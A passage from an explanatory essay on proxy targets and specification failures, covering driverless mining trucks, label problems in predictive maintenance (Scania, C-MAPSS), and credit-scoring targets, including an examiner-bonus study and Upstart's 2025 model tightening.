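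Incident counts are a proxy for safety, and they depend on how staff file reports. The researchers first searched only for health and safety incidents and missed some they already knew about. Staff had classified a significant share of the driverless-truck incidents as financial. A manager who looked only at the safety category would have overestimated the trucks' safety. The study also covers a single mine, and some incidents may never have been reported.

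Company figures also suggest that automation reduces collisions. BHP said in 2022 that its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without autonomous trucks. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the manned sites in other ways, but they conclude that automation appears to have made collisions about ten times less likely. Both companies have invested heavily in the technology, so an independent comparison of similar mines, before and after automation, would be stronger evidence than either figure.

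### Western Australia's code of practice

Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum published early guidance on these risks in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The code covers how to control autonomous machines and develop safe procedures for working with them. Mines may follow another method if it is at least as safe, according to a summary by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety partnership. Inspectors can refer to the code when they issue an improvement notice.

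The code leaves a lot to each operator. After the March 2019 collision, Mining Technology noted that the code contained no specific advice on heavy rain beyond a general reference to suspending work in adverse weather. A senior state inspector has defended this approach, arguing that rules based on managing risk rather than prescribing details allow the technology to develop. A list of fixed requirements could become outdated quickly and might omit the next unusual condition. But unless companies share their near misses, every mine has to discover for itself which conditions its trucks' instructions lack.

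WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the official page for the code, states that one aim is to help operators demonstrate that a system is "safe and performing as designed". The truck that slid into the bank in 2017 was performing as designed but was not safe, so the two need separate tests. To check safety, a mine has to test the system in conditions its design left out, for example by wetting a ramp, or by cutting the wireless signal while an excavator's operator is out of the cab and a truck is under close control.

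The regulator told Australia's Mining Monthly that it was reviewing the code to reflect newer safety laws and changes in technology. In February 2025 the official page still referred to the 1994 mining safety law. In August 2026 the state issued a separate WorkSafe WA code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, which covers haul road design and maintenance as well as traffic plans.

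## What does a predictive maintenance model learn to predict?

Predictive maintenance means scheduling repairs from a model's forecast of failure instead of a fixed timetable. A mine that replaces the water pump on each haul truck every 5,000 hours throws away many good pumps, but if it waits for pumps to break, it loses trucks in the middle of a shift. A good forecast for each pump would avoid both problems.

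Developers train a predictive maintenance model on events recorded as failures in maintenance records. These records mostly show what operators reported and what mechanics did in response, which can differ a good deal from what happened inside the machine.

### What counts as a failure?

In *Managing streamed sensor data for mobile equipment prognostics*, Griffiths, Corrêa and colleagues (2022) studied nine months of data from a mining excavator. The sensors produced 45 million rows, but the data included only 21 hydraulic failures, each a fault code that the machine's operator had picked. Operators choose a code partly from the readings in the cab, so a model that predicts the code from sensor data partly learns how operators react to their instruments. Nobody knows how bad the damage is until technicians open the machine, and Griffiths and colleagues warn that the true outcome is uncertain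 in many industrial datasets.

Work orders, which record each maintenance job, cover far more than worn-out parts. In *Why autonomous assets are good for reliability*, Hodkiewicz, Batsioudis and colleagues examined ten years of work orders for eight mining shovels and found that air conditioners, ladders, seats and mirrors can significantly affect a shovel's reliability. A broken air conditioner may be a good reason to stop a shovel with a driver in the cab. But a model trained on every stoppage would also learn to predict broken seats, and those predictions would be useless for a driverless machine.

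Someone has to decide which work orders count as failures. *Semi-automated Estimation of Reliability Measures from Maintenance Work Order Records* (Bikaun and Hodkiewicz) describes this as slow manual work that depends on each engineer's own rules. *Cleaning historical maintenance work order data for reliability analysis* (Hodkiewicz and Ho, 2016) reports that engineers often leave these decisions undocumented. Two engineers could extract different labels from the same records, and a model trained on either set could score well when tested against that set.

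Developers have begun to use language models to label maintenance records. Experts needed 231 hours to label the wind-turbine work orders in *KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders* (2023). Malyi, Shek and colleagues used a language model to relabel 16,316 records from 280 turbines in about seven hours of recorded processing time in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026). They had selected jobs marked as corrective or predictive, but some of the records described routine servicing, inspections, resets or upgrades.

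In a check of 800 records against their source text, 95% of the system codes passed, but only 78% of the failure-mode results did. The check was fairly lenient, since some labels passed unless the text contradicted them. A separate review of selected action labels found unsupported actions and unclear boundaries between categories, so counting the labels could give misleading totals.

*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes a similar effort to assign 137 failure and maintenance codes to unlabelled work orders. Corrective jobs on one chiller clustered in summer. The chiller may have broken down more under heavy load, or people may have noticed its faults only in hot weather. Better labels make old records easier to use, but they can't supply information that technicians never recorded.

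### Pumps that never got the chance to fail

Early replacement hides how long a part would have lasted. Suppose a mine fits 100 new pumps and replaces each one when it fails or reaches 5,000 hours. Twenty fail, after 3,000 hours on average, and mechanics remove the other 80 in working order. An engineer who looks only at the failed pumps would estimate an average life of 3,000 hours. Treating all 100 replacements as failures gives 4,600 hours. Both figures are too low, because the 80 working pumps would have lasted beyond 5,000 hours.

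Statisticians call the 80 unfinished lifetimes censored. If a pump's risk of failure did not rise with age, the right estimate of the average lifetime would be the total running time divided by the number of failures, or 460,000/20 = 23,000 hours. Real pumps wear out, so the true average is probably lower, but these records can't show by how much because no pump ran past 5,000 hours.

The label "replaced" also fails the perfect-forecaster test described earlier. A model that predicted every replacement exactly would forecast replacement at 5,000 hours for most pumps, which is the timetable the mine was trying to improve on. If the mine scheduled repairs from that model, it would have a specification failure that more data of the same kind would not fix.

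Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, study how an operator could learn the cheapest interval for replacing a whole group of machines. Their cost per unit of time is

c(k) = (c_b + c_f × N × M(k)) / k,

where k is the interval between group replacements, c_b is the cost of replacing the group, c_f is the cost of a single failure, N is the number of machines and M(k) is the expected number of failures per machine in that time. A short interval wastes good parts, and a long one allows more breakdowns.

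Running the machines for an interval of k also shows what every shorter interval would have cost, but not what a longer one would. A cautious mine can therefore keep replacing pumps too early without collecting the evidence that would show it. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni propose algorithms that try different intervals, and another that estimates lifetimes from both failed and censored parts. That last algorithm had the lowest costs in their numerical experiments, which did not involve a working fleet.

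### Warnings that erase their own evidence

When a correct warning leads to a repair, the repair prevents the failure that would have confirmed the warning. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, of which 60 are for pumps that would have failed within a month. Mechanics replace all 100 pumps, and none fails. If the developers label only breakdowns as failures, all 100 alerts look like false alarms, and a retrained model may learn that the warning signs are harmless. If they count every replacement as a failure, all 100 alerts look correct, including the 40 for pumps that would not have failed within the month.

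This is a version of the selective-labels problem, with a repaired pump in place of a rejected loan applicant. *Predictive maintenance on event logs* (2020), a study of cash machines, addresses part of the problem. When it tests a model on past data, it ignores every alert after the first, because in real use the first alert would have brought a technician whose work changed the machine's behaviour.

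Some operators ask experts to judge the alerts. In *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems* (2021), specialists who monitor X-ray scanners accept each alert or mark it as a false alarm, and the developers retrain the model on those verdicts. This works well if the specialists are right, but if they routinely dismiss an early sign of damage, the model learns to stop reporting it, and its agreement with the specialists improves. A mine could recover some of the missing evidence by having mechanics record how worn each removed part was, although wear doesn't show exactly how many hours the part had left.

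### Accuracy and cost at Scania

Even with perfect labels, developers can choose the wrong model if they judge it by accuracy. The Swedish truck maker Scania (2016) released data for a competition to detect failures of a component in the air pressure system, which supplies air for braking and gear changes. The test set has 16,000 cases, and *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) gives the split as 15,625 negative cases and 375 failures. Scania set the cost of an unnecessary workshop check at 10 and the cost of a missed failure at 500.

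| Approach | False alarms | Missed failures | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 375 | 97.7% | 187,500 |
| Flag every truck | 15,625 | 0 | 2.3% | 156,250 |
| Example model | 500 | 10 | 96.8% | 10,000 |
| Competition winner | 542 | 9 | 96.6% | 9,920 |
| Second place | 490 | 12 | 96.9% | 10,900 |
| Third place | 398 | 15 | 97.4% | 11,480 |

Never raising an alarm is more accurate than any of the models but costs at least 16 times as much. Ranking by accuracy would have reversed the order of the top three contestants. Flagging every truck costs less than flagging none, even though almost all of the flags are wrong.

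As with the lender's break-even risk, the two costs determine when an alarm is worthwhile. If a truck's probability of failure is p, ignoring it has an expected cost of 500p, while checking it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The check is cheaper when

500p > 10(1 − p), so p > 10 / (10 + 500) ≈ 2%.

A workshop following this rule should expect most of its alarms to be false. About 40% of the winner's alarms were correct, which is excellent given these costs. Mechanics who see mostly healthy trucks may conclude that the system doesn't work, so the operator needs to explain why the threshold is so low.

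Other businesses need very different thresholds. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) gives a realistic but invented example in which a correct prediction saves $44 and a false alarm costs $55. An alarm is then worth raising only when the probability of failure exceeds 55/(44 + 55), or about 56%, whereas a 10% risk would justify a check at Scania.

The negative cases in Scania's data are trucks with faults in other components, not healthy trucks, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would raise alarms across an ordinary fleet. If the winning model's error rates held in such a fleet, its alarms would save money only if more than about one truck in 1,400 had the fault.

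### Component X

Scania released a larger dataset for a 2024 competition, covering an engine part it calls Component X. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) labels a part as failed if a workshop had replaced it or marked it as repaired. By that definition, the part failed in 2,272 of the 23,550 trucks in the training data. Later work can overlook the difference between a repair and a failure. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), for example, describes the same repair flag as showing whether a failure was observed.

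Contestants had to sort trucks into five classes by how soon the repair would come, from class 0 (more than 48 time steps away) to class 4 (six or fewer). The penalty was 7 to 10 for an unnecessary check on a class 0 truck, depending on how urgent the false warning was, and 200 to 500 for missing a coming repair entirely.

In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) report a test cost of 37,733 for their chosen model, compared with 39,123 for the best earlier result they cite. The model correctly identified 51 of the 60 trucks in class 4, but it also assigned 2,928 of the 4,903 class 0 trucks to class 4. Unnecessary checks on class 0 trucks made up 82% of its total cost. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance back into a kind of preventive maintenance.

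Calling every truck healthy would cost 56,100, and putting every truck in class 4 would cost 49,671. The cost of Dimidov and colleagues' model is 24% lower than the second figure, a real but modest gain. One of the earlier published results they list is also exactly 49,671, so that model may simply have put every truck in class 4.

That gain depends heavily on the price of a check. If unnecessary checks cost 60% more than Scania's experts assumed, the same alarms would be more expensive than raising none. The cost table is also a proxy for what a fleet manager wants. It assigns the same cost to the first unnecessary check as to the three-thousandth, although a workshop with a queue of healthy trucks might have no room for one about to break down.

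Most of the false alarms are prediction errors, since a perfect forecaster of the label would have a cost of zero. The way the training data was built may have contributed. Dimidov and colleagues kept only each truck's last reading, which for a repaired truck usually came just before the repair. As a result, about 8.5% of their training examples were in class 4, compared with 1.2% of the test cases.

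The component's time in use influenced the model more than any other input, and low to medium values pushed the prediction towards imminent failure. This is odd for a part that wears out with use. One possible explanation is that the records of repaired trucks stop at the repair, while trucks whose part survived have longer records. The model may then have learned to treat a long record as a sign of a healthy truck, although the record's length reflects when the data ended and is a poor guide to wear.

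### Early and late forecasts for jet engines

NASA's C-MAPSS data avoid the problem of hidden lifetimes by simulating jet engines. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* describes how the developers made a fault in each engine worsen at a randomly chosen rate. No mechanic intervenes, so the damage can continue until the engine fails. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, explain that records of real machines running to failure are rare because they are expensive to collect and companies often can't share them. NASA published the true remaining lives of the test engines in four of the simulated datasets but withheld them for a 2008 competition, so outsiders can't always check a forecast themselves.

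The standard score for these data penalises late forecasts more than early ones. Let d be the predicted remaining life minus the true remaining life, in operating cycles. As *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) sets out, the penalty for each engine is

e^(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0 (early), or e^(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0 (late),

and the total is the sum over all engines, with lower totals being better.

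| Size of error | Penalty if early | Penalty if late |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cycles | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 50 cycles | 46 | 147 |
| 100 cycles | 2,190 | 22,025 |

The score favors slightly early forecasts. If an engine is equally likely to have 80 or 120 cycles left, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 96, slightly less than the average of 100. Avoiding very large errors matters much more, since one forecast that is 100 cycles late adds as much to the total as more than 3,400 forecasts that are 20 cycles late. A model could therefore be more accurate than another for almost every engine and still get a worse total score because of one very large error.

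*Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, justifies the asymmetry by arguing that late maintenance can cause a failure in flight, while early maintenance only wastes money. That ordering is sensible, but the formula contains no repair costs, and an airline and a mine would weigh the two errors differently. The formula also gives a forecast 20 cycles late the same penalty whether the engine has 200 cycles left or 10. With 200 left, there would be time for later forecasts to correct the mistake.

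*Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) calls the score a de facto standard, but also reports the share of forecasts within 20% of the true remaining life. That measure becomes stricter as failure approaches, allowing an error of 40 cycles when 200 remain but only 2 when 10 remain. Published results can be hard to compare even with a common score. Ramasso and Saxena reviewed 40 publications and found evaluation methods so inconsistent that some comparisons between the publications were invalid.

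### What do working fleets report?

Offline tests can't show whether mechanics act on the alerts or whether the fleet saves money. Only about a fifth of the papers covered by *A Survey on Predictive Maintenance for Industry 4.0* (2020) compared predictive maintenance with a conventional policy, and field trials can be very small. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a field validation on five vehicles, the first published of its kind to the researchers' knowledge. The system detected all six wear-related services, with an average timing error of 12 days. Six events are too few to establish reliability, since a system that detects 61% of services on average would still detect all six about one time in twenty. The researchers also identified the services from the points where a component's recorded wear reset, so the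 test measured how well the predictions matched servicing rather than failure.

*Military Readiness* (2022), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the most detailed public account of savings on heavy vehicles. It reports that the Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding $24 million in costs over six years on about 2,500 tactical wheeled vehicles, or about $1,600 per vehicle per year. Trucking industry sources claim $2,000 to $12,500 per truck, but military and commercial trucks do different work, so the gap doesn't prove that the industry exaggerates.

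The Marine Corps reported 32% less downtime and 69% fewer maintenance hours for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months. Some of the saved hours may have come from dropping redundant scheduled jobs, which doesn't require an accurate forecast. GAO notes that these successes come from limited experience and that the military services generally lacked measures for evaluating the results, relying partly on professional judgement. Calculating avoided costs also requires estimating what would have broken without the system, which can't be observed once the parts have been repaired.

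GAO also found that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. They had only begun to let units order parts before the old ones broke. Even a correct forecast does little good if a unit can't get the part.

Suppliers of mining equipment and software publish larger figures with less explanation. Caterpillar's *Predict. Prevent. Perform. How Condition Monitoring Helps You Turn Downtime Into Uptime* describes a customer whose equipment was available over 3% more of the time, which it values at nearly $100 million in "potential production value". The mine would earn that money only if it could use the extra hours, since a truck waiting in a queue is available but produces nothing. Absolutdata's *AI-Based Operations Scheduler Optimizes Maintenance, Saves $200M* credits its software with saving an unnamed mining company over $200 million, halving engine replacement costs and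 drastically reducing false critical alarms. It gives no comparison group for the savings.

Komatsu's *Early detection reduces unplanned maintenance* (2024) is more specific but covers only one haul truck. An alert about low exhaust temperatures led an analyst to find a drop in the truck's coolant pressure. This shows that an alert can lead a person to a real fault, but not how often alerts do so, because a supplier has little reason to publish the ones that led nowhere.

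There is little public evidence of predictive maintenance failing in mines. None of these deployment accounts gives all three figures that together would show whether a system was worth having: the number of false alarms, the share of alerts that mechanics ignored, and the cost of unnecessary repairs. The argument that models are trained on the wrong target therefore rests mainly on how the labels are made, not on a documented loss at a particular mine.

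Companies have reasons to keep such results private. Kharazian and colleagues list confidentiality agreements, privacy law, disputes over who owns the data and reluctance to reveal how often parts fail. Scania published its data only after hiding the component's identity and altering some of the repair rates. A mine that has paid for a system may not want to disclose that the system performed badly, or may not know that it did. When a mechanic replaces a good pump because of a false alarm, the truck goes back to work and the work order looks the same as one for a replacement that prevented a breakdown.

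## Does predicting default give lenders the loans they want?

A lender can predict default well and still turn away some of its most profitable customers. Lenders usually choose default as the outcome to predict because it costs them money and they can observe it within months. But the profit from a customer also depends on how long she keeps borrowing, how quickly she repays and what interest she pays.

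### How lenders build a credit score

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. To build one, a lender checks what happened to each of its past loans over a fixed period, called the outcome window. For example, it might follow every loan from 2024 for twelve months and label as bad any that fell three months behind. A model then learns to predict this label from what the lender knew on the day of application, such as income, existing debts and past missed payments. Some lenders use machine learning, and others a simple scorecard that adds up points.

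Lenders often convert the predicted probability of default, p, into a score:

score = a + b × ln((1 − p) / p).

The constants a and b only set the scale. If a score of 600 means 20 good loans for every bad one, and each extra 20 points doubles those odds, then 600 corresponds to a default risk of 4.8% and 620 to a risk of 2.4%. The lender chooses a cut-off and approves applicants who score above it.

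The outcome window affects which borrowers count as good. With a three-month window, a lender can update its model quickly, but a borrower who stops paying in the fourth month counts as good. A longer window fixes that problem, but if it covers only one loan, a customer who never returns gets the same label as one who takes out five more.

### Ranking by default and ranking by profit

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a lender for £300. The lender would lose £200 on an early default and earn £60 on a first loan repaid on time. Ana will probably repay, but she won't borrow again. Ben is more likely to default, but if he repays, he will keep borrowing, and the lender will earn £300 from him in total.

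| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of early default | 5% | 30% |
| Expected profit on the first loan | £47 | −£18 |
| Expected lifetime profit | £47 | £150 |

The break-even risk on a first loan is 60/260, or about 23%. A lender using that cut-off approves Ana and rejects Ben, even though Ben is worth three times as much to the lender. Its estimates of their default risks are already correct, so better calibration would not change the decision.

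If the lender knew for certain who would default early, it could lend to Ben only when he was going to repay, which would solve much of the problem. But it would still reject someone who misses early payments, catches up and then borrows for years. In practice, lenders can only estimate the probability of default, so they also need to know how much a good customer is worth.

### Examiners paid to avoid early defaults

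The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from a lender where people, not software, made the decisions. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied 45,507 first-time applications to a British company whose first loans averaged about £290 and carried an annual interest rate of more than 600%. Borrowers in good standing after a month could "top up" their loan to its original amount, and these top-ups over the next year or two produced most of the lender's profit. Repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

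The company's loan examiners could approve or reject anyone above a minimum credit score. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The company used such a short-term measure because about 10% of examiners left each month, so few would have stayed long enough to collect a bonus for long-run profit.

Dobbie and colleagues explain with a simple model how this bonus could disadvantage some groups. Let L be the long-run profit an examiner expects from an applicant, β the strength of the link between that profit and the short-term result, b the bonus rate and t the examiner's threshold for approving a loan. The examiner approves if

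bβL ≥ t, or equivalently L ≥ t / (bβ).

If b is 1 and t is £100, an applicant from a group with β = 0.5 needs an expected profit of £200. A group with less predictable incomes and more early defaults might have a β of 0.25, and its applicants would need £400. An unprejudiced examiner would therefore apply a stricter profit standard to the second group.

To test this, the researchers needed to know how profitable marginal applicants were, those whom some examiners would approve and others would reject. Branches assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation, matching immigrants with examiners of the same background, and some examiners were more lenient than others. Suppose two examiners each see 1,000 similar applicants. The strict one approves 600, who bring in £150,000, and the lenient one approves 700, who bring in £183,000. The extra 100 loans bring in £33,000, so marginal applicants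 are worth an average of £330 each. This assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one approves.

If examiners were maximising long-run profit, marginal applicants from every group should have been about equally profitable. They were not, as these differences show (the 95% ranges in brackets follow from the published standard errors):

| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in early default |
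|---|---|---|
| Immigrants minus native-born | £570 (230 to 910) | −2.5 points (−25 to 20) |
| Older minus younger | £347 (28 to 668) | −14.4 points (−35 to 6) |
| Women minus men | −£10 (−262 to 241) | −8.3 points (−32 to 15) |

Examiners were rejecting immigrants and older people who would have earned the company more than the native-born and younger applicants it accepted. Comparing average borrowers would have hidden most of this difference, because averages include many people whom every examiner would approve. The average immigrant borrower was only about £102 more profitable than the average native-born one.

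None of the differences in early default is statistically significant, which Dobbie and colleagues take as evidence that examiners treated the groups equally on the measure that determined their bonuses. But the estimates are imprecise. If examiners were prejudiced against older applicants, the older applicants they only just approved would default less often than the younger ones they only just approved, and a gap of 14.4 points is also consistent with that.

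Two other findings support the bonus explanation. Immigrants usually dealt with examiners of their own background, which makes ethnic prejudice a less likely explanation. Immigrants and older applicants also had higher predicted profits than others with the same predicted default risk, as the model requires. But these differences were only £38 and £24, much smaller than the gaps at the margin, so the bonus may not fully explain those gaps.

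The published profit estimates are also hard to reconcile. The company earned about £334 per marginal applicant overall, yet the separate estimates for men and women are both below £175, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their exact size. The profit measure is payments received minus money lent, which leaves out staff and funding costs, but plausible differences in those costs are too small to explain the gaps.

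### Machine learning as the repair

Examiners at the British lender pursued the wrong target, and machine learning offered a way to fix that. Dobbie and colleagues trained one model to predict early default and another to predict long-run profit, then compared the models' choices with the examiners'.

The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. Their extra rejections lowered the default rate by 2.3 points, so examiners had some skill at avoiding early defaults, but the rejections also lowered profit by £29 per applicant. Rejecting the same number of people at random would have been better for profit. If the company had used the profit model to choose whom to reject, profit would have risen by £38 per applicant, or £33 without using nationality, age or gender. The default model would have lowered the default rate by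 4.8 points, about twice as much as the examiners did.

Dobbie and colleagues also estimate that using the profit model for marginal decisions would have earned the company about £163 more per applicant. Across all applicants, the gain would have been £55. These gains equal 61% and 21% of the average profit of £267 from people who took out a loan. Both estimates are probably too high because they assume that the model perfectly predicts the profit from people who never borrowed. The £38 figure is more reliable because it is based on applicants who got loans from the most lenient examiners, so the company knew how profitable those applicants were.

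This is a specification failure. The examiners behaved much as their bonuses encouraged them to, and the company lost long-run profit, its own preferred measure of success. Replacing them with a model trained on early default would have automated the same mistake. The profit model would fix the company's problem but might not be good for borrowers, because the effects of such expensive credit on them are largely unknown.

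### Profit by race and gender at an online lender

At a large American online lender, where software made every approval and pricing decision, the main problem was prediction error. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, analysed 79,251 three-year loans that the lender made in 2019. For each group of borrowers they calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate r at which the discounted repayments equal the amount lent:

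amount lent = Σ (repayment in month m) / (1 + r)^(m/12).

For example, a lender that lends $1,000 and receives a single payment of $1,100 a year later earns 10%.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. These gaps were the opposite of what the lender intended, because it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and its average targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. Even if it had wanted the same return from everyone, accurate pricing of risk should have made the groups about equally profitable.

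Comparing default rates would have been a worse test than comparing returns. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default about four times as often even though the lender used the same rule for both. Comparing returns avoids this problem as long as the lender charges riskier borrowers enough interest to make up for their defaults.

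The lender would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same information about applicants, leaving out race and gender. The model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The lender's interest rates followed a similar pattern. At the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. Black borrowers were therefore getting relatively cheap loans for their risk, while women were paying too much. To check whether some groups were better at shopping around, the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had accepted their first offer, and the gaps remained.

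A perfect forecast of each borrower's repayments would have let the lender set accurate prices and removed the gaps, so the choice of target doesn't seem to have caused them. When the researchers added race and gender to their model, its forecasts became accurate for every group. They estimate that using such a model would lower approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise approvals of women by about 1.5, but American fair-lending law forbids lenders from using one.

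The study has important limits. It inferred race and gender partly from names, since lenders may not collect this information for most loans. Returns on loans the lender made can't show whether it discriminated against people it turned away. Each return also covers a single loan, so the lender could still have been rejecting people like Ben, who become valuable only when they borrow again.

### Applicants the lender turned away

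Credit models learn from approved loans, so lenders have to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The usual correction, reject inference, assigns estimated outcomes to some or all rejected applicants and retrains the model with them included.

Estimates of how rejected applicants would have repaid often come from the model that needs correcting. Suppose a model trained on approved loans predicts that 30% of rejected applicants would default, when the true figure is 50%. If the lender labels 30% of them as defaults and retrains, the new model will tend to reproduce the old estimate, because the added records contain no new information about how those people repay.

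*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, shows how such a check can become circular. It applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones, and none of them scored as low-risk. The study concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The model agreed with the earlier decisions, which could also happen if both undervalued the same kind of business. The check would have been more informative if many rejected applicants had scored well, since that disagreement would have been worth investigating.

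Kozodoi and colleagues tested corrections using data from Monedo, the lender that approved some applications at random. They found that their version of reject inference, which adds labels only for selected rejected applicants, had modest potential to improve a model. Correcting the evaluation was more useful. Their evaluation method accounts for uncertainty about rejected applicants when estimating how well a model will perform on everyone who applies. They estimate that using it to decide what share of applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%. Tests on past customers make defaults look too rare, so it makes sense that a better evaluation would help even if the model's ranking stayed the same.

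Random approvals like Monedo's provide direct evidence but are expensive. The British lender got some of the same information at no extra cost because lenient examiners approved people whom strict ones would have rejected. This works only for applicants whom at least one examiner would approve. It also requires assigning applicants to examiners almost at random, since lenient examiners might otherwise see better applicants.

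Filling in missing outcomes doesn't correct a wrong target. Even if a lender knew exactly which rejected applicants would have defaulted within six months, it still wouldn't know which would have become long-term customers.

### Upstart's tightening in 2025

Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning models assess and price loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the third quarter of 2025, its model became more conservative while applications rose by more than 30% from the previous quarter. The conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart (2025) defines this rate as the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for a loan offer, so it depends on both how many applicants the model approves and how many of them accept their offers.

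If the rate had stayed at 23.9%, the same number of requests would have produced about 69,000 more loans. Managers said the model's caution was by far the main cause of the fall. It approved fewer people, charged higher interest rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Upstart also began counting requests for home loans that quarter, which it said would have lowered earlier rates by less than half a percentage point. Its marketing had also reached people who were somewhat less likely to get a loan.

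In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), managers gave three reasons for this caution:

- The company's index of how economic conditions affect borrowers had risen by almost 0.2 points during the quarter before falling back.
- Borrowers were repaying faster. This is usually a good sign, but it leaves less time for loans to earn interest that offsets defaults, so the model raised rates to compensate.
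- Some of the apparent change in risk was measurement error, because Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy.

Suppose a lender tracks 10,000 borrowers, of whom 1% default in a typical month. By chance alone, the monthly rate will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. A model that reacts fully to a reading of 1.2% will raise its estimate of risk by a fifth because of measurement error, even though the underlying risk hasn't changed. Halving this range would require four times as many borrowers or averaging over four months, and averaging would delay the response to a real downturn. Paul Gu, then Upstart's chief technology officer, said the company had found ways to halve the measurement error, which it expected to halve unwanted monthly swings in conversion.

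Managers were less consistent about whether the model had made a mistake. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said it may have been "overreacting" but also called its caution "a feature, not a bug". He told analysts that Upstart regards the model as always right and doesn't overrule it, although Gu described the caution as partly a deliberate choice by the company. Upstart said in a press release that the system was performing exactly as designed. A system can perform as designed and still need a different design, as with the driverless truck that slid into a bank, and Upstart was already changing the design of its system.

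American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's loans totalled $2.9 billion, against the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and that its shares opened almost 15% lower the next day. John Hecht of Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market. David Scharf of Citizens questioned how different Upstart's model was from those of other lenders that use machine learning. On the earnings call, a JPMorgan analyst pointed out that two competitors, LendingClub and SoFi, had reported very strong lending. Their strong results make a broad deterioration among borrowers less likely, but the two companies may serve different customers or have taken more risk.

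An investor sued Upstart in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports his allegation that Model 22, the latest version of the company's lending model, was too conservative and reduced approvals and revenue. The complaint, published by Rosen Law Firm (2026), adds that Upstart had raised its 2025 revenue forecast to about $1.055 billion, citing improvements from the model. The company lowered that forecast to $1.035 billion after the third quarter. The D&O Diary's *Lending platform hit with AI related securities suit* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action against Upstart and some of its executives. These are allegations, and a court could find that Upstart misled investors without deciding whether the model's lending decisions were sensible.

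An earlier lawsuit, from May 2022, made nearly the opposite complaint. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, it alleged that Upstart's model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates. After that criticism, Upstart had good reason to build a model that responded quickly to economic changes, even if it sometimes raised false alarms.

Upstart's lending recovered in 2026. PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was 42% higher than a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue rose 34% from a year earlier, but the company cut its full-year forecast from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, according to FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). Gu, by then chief executive, again cited economic pressure. Pape's *Who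 loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (2026) reports that Upstart also plans to open a national bank that would become the main lender on its platform, though investors would continue to buy the loans.

The 2025 episode looks mostly like noisy estimation combined with some reasonable caution. A perfect forecast of defaults and repayment speeds would have prevented the overreaction, so there is little sign that Upstart was predicting the wrong thing. Responding to faster repayments was sound, because they reduce the interest a loan earns. The measurement error was a fault, and Upstart's claim that it could halve the error within a few months suggests that much of it was avoidable.

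How strongly the model should react to a weak signal is a separate decision that depends on what each mistake costs. If the model tightens lending unnecessarily, Upstart loses fees, which fell about 6% short of its own expectations that quarter. If it misses a real downturn, the banks and investors who fund the loans lose money and may stop funding them. Some false alarms are therefore worth accepting, as they were for Scania's truck repairs, but Upstart has not published the costs needed to work out how many.

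Upstart's growth in 2026 doesn't show whether its caution was justified, since demand, funding and new products also affect revenue. To judge that, we would need to know how the people it turned away in the summer of 2025 would have repaid. Upstart could have collected some of this evidence by continuing to approve a small random share of applicants under the earlier, looser standard.

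## What happens when borrowers and lenders learn which numbers count?

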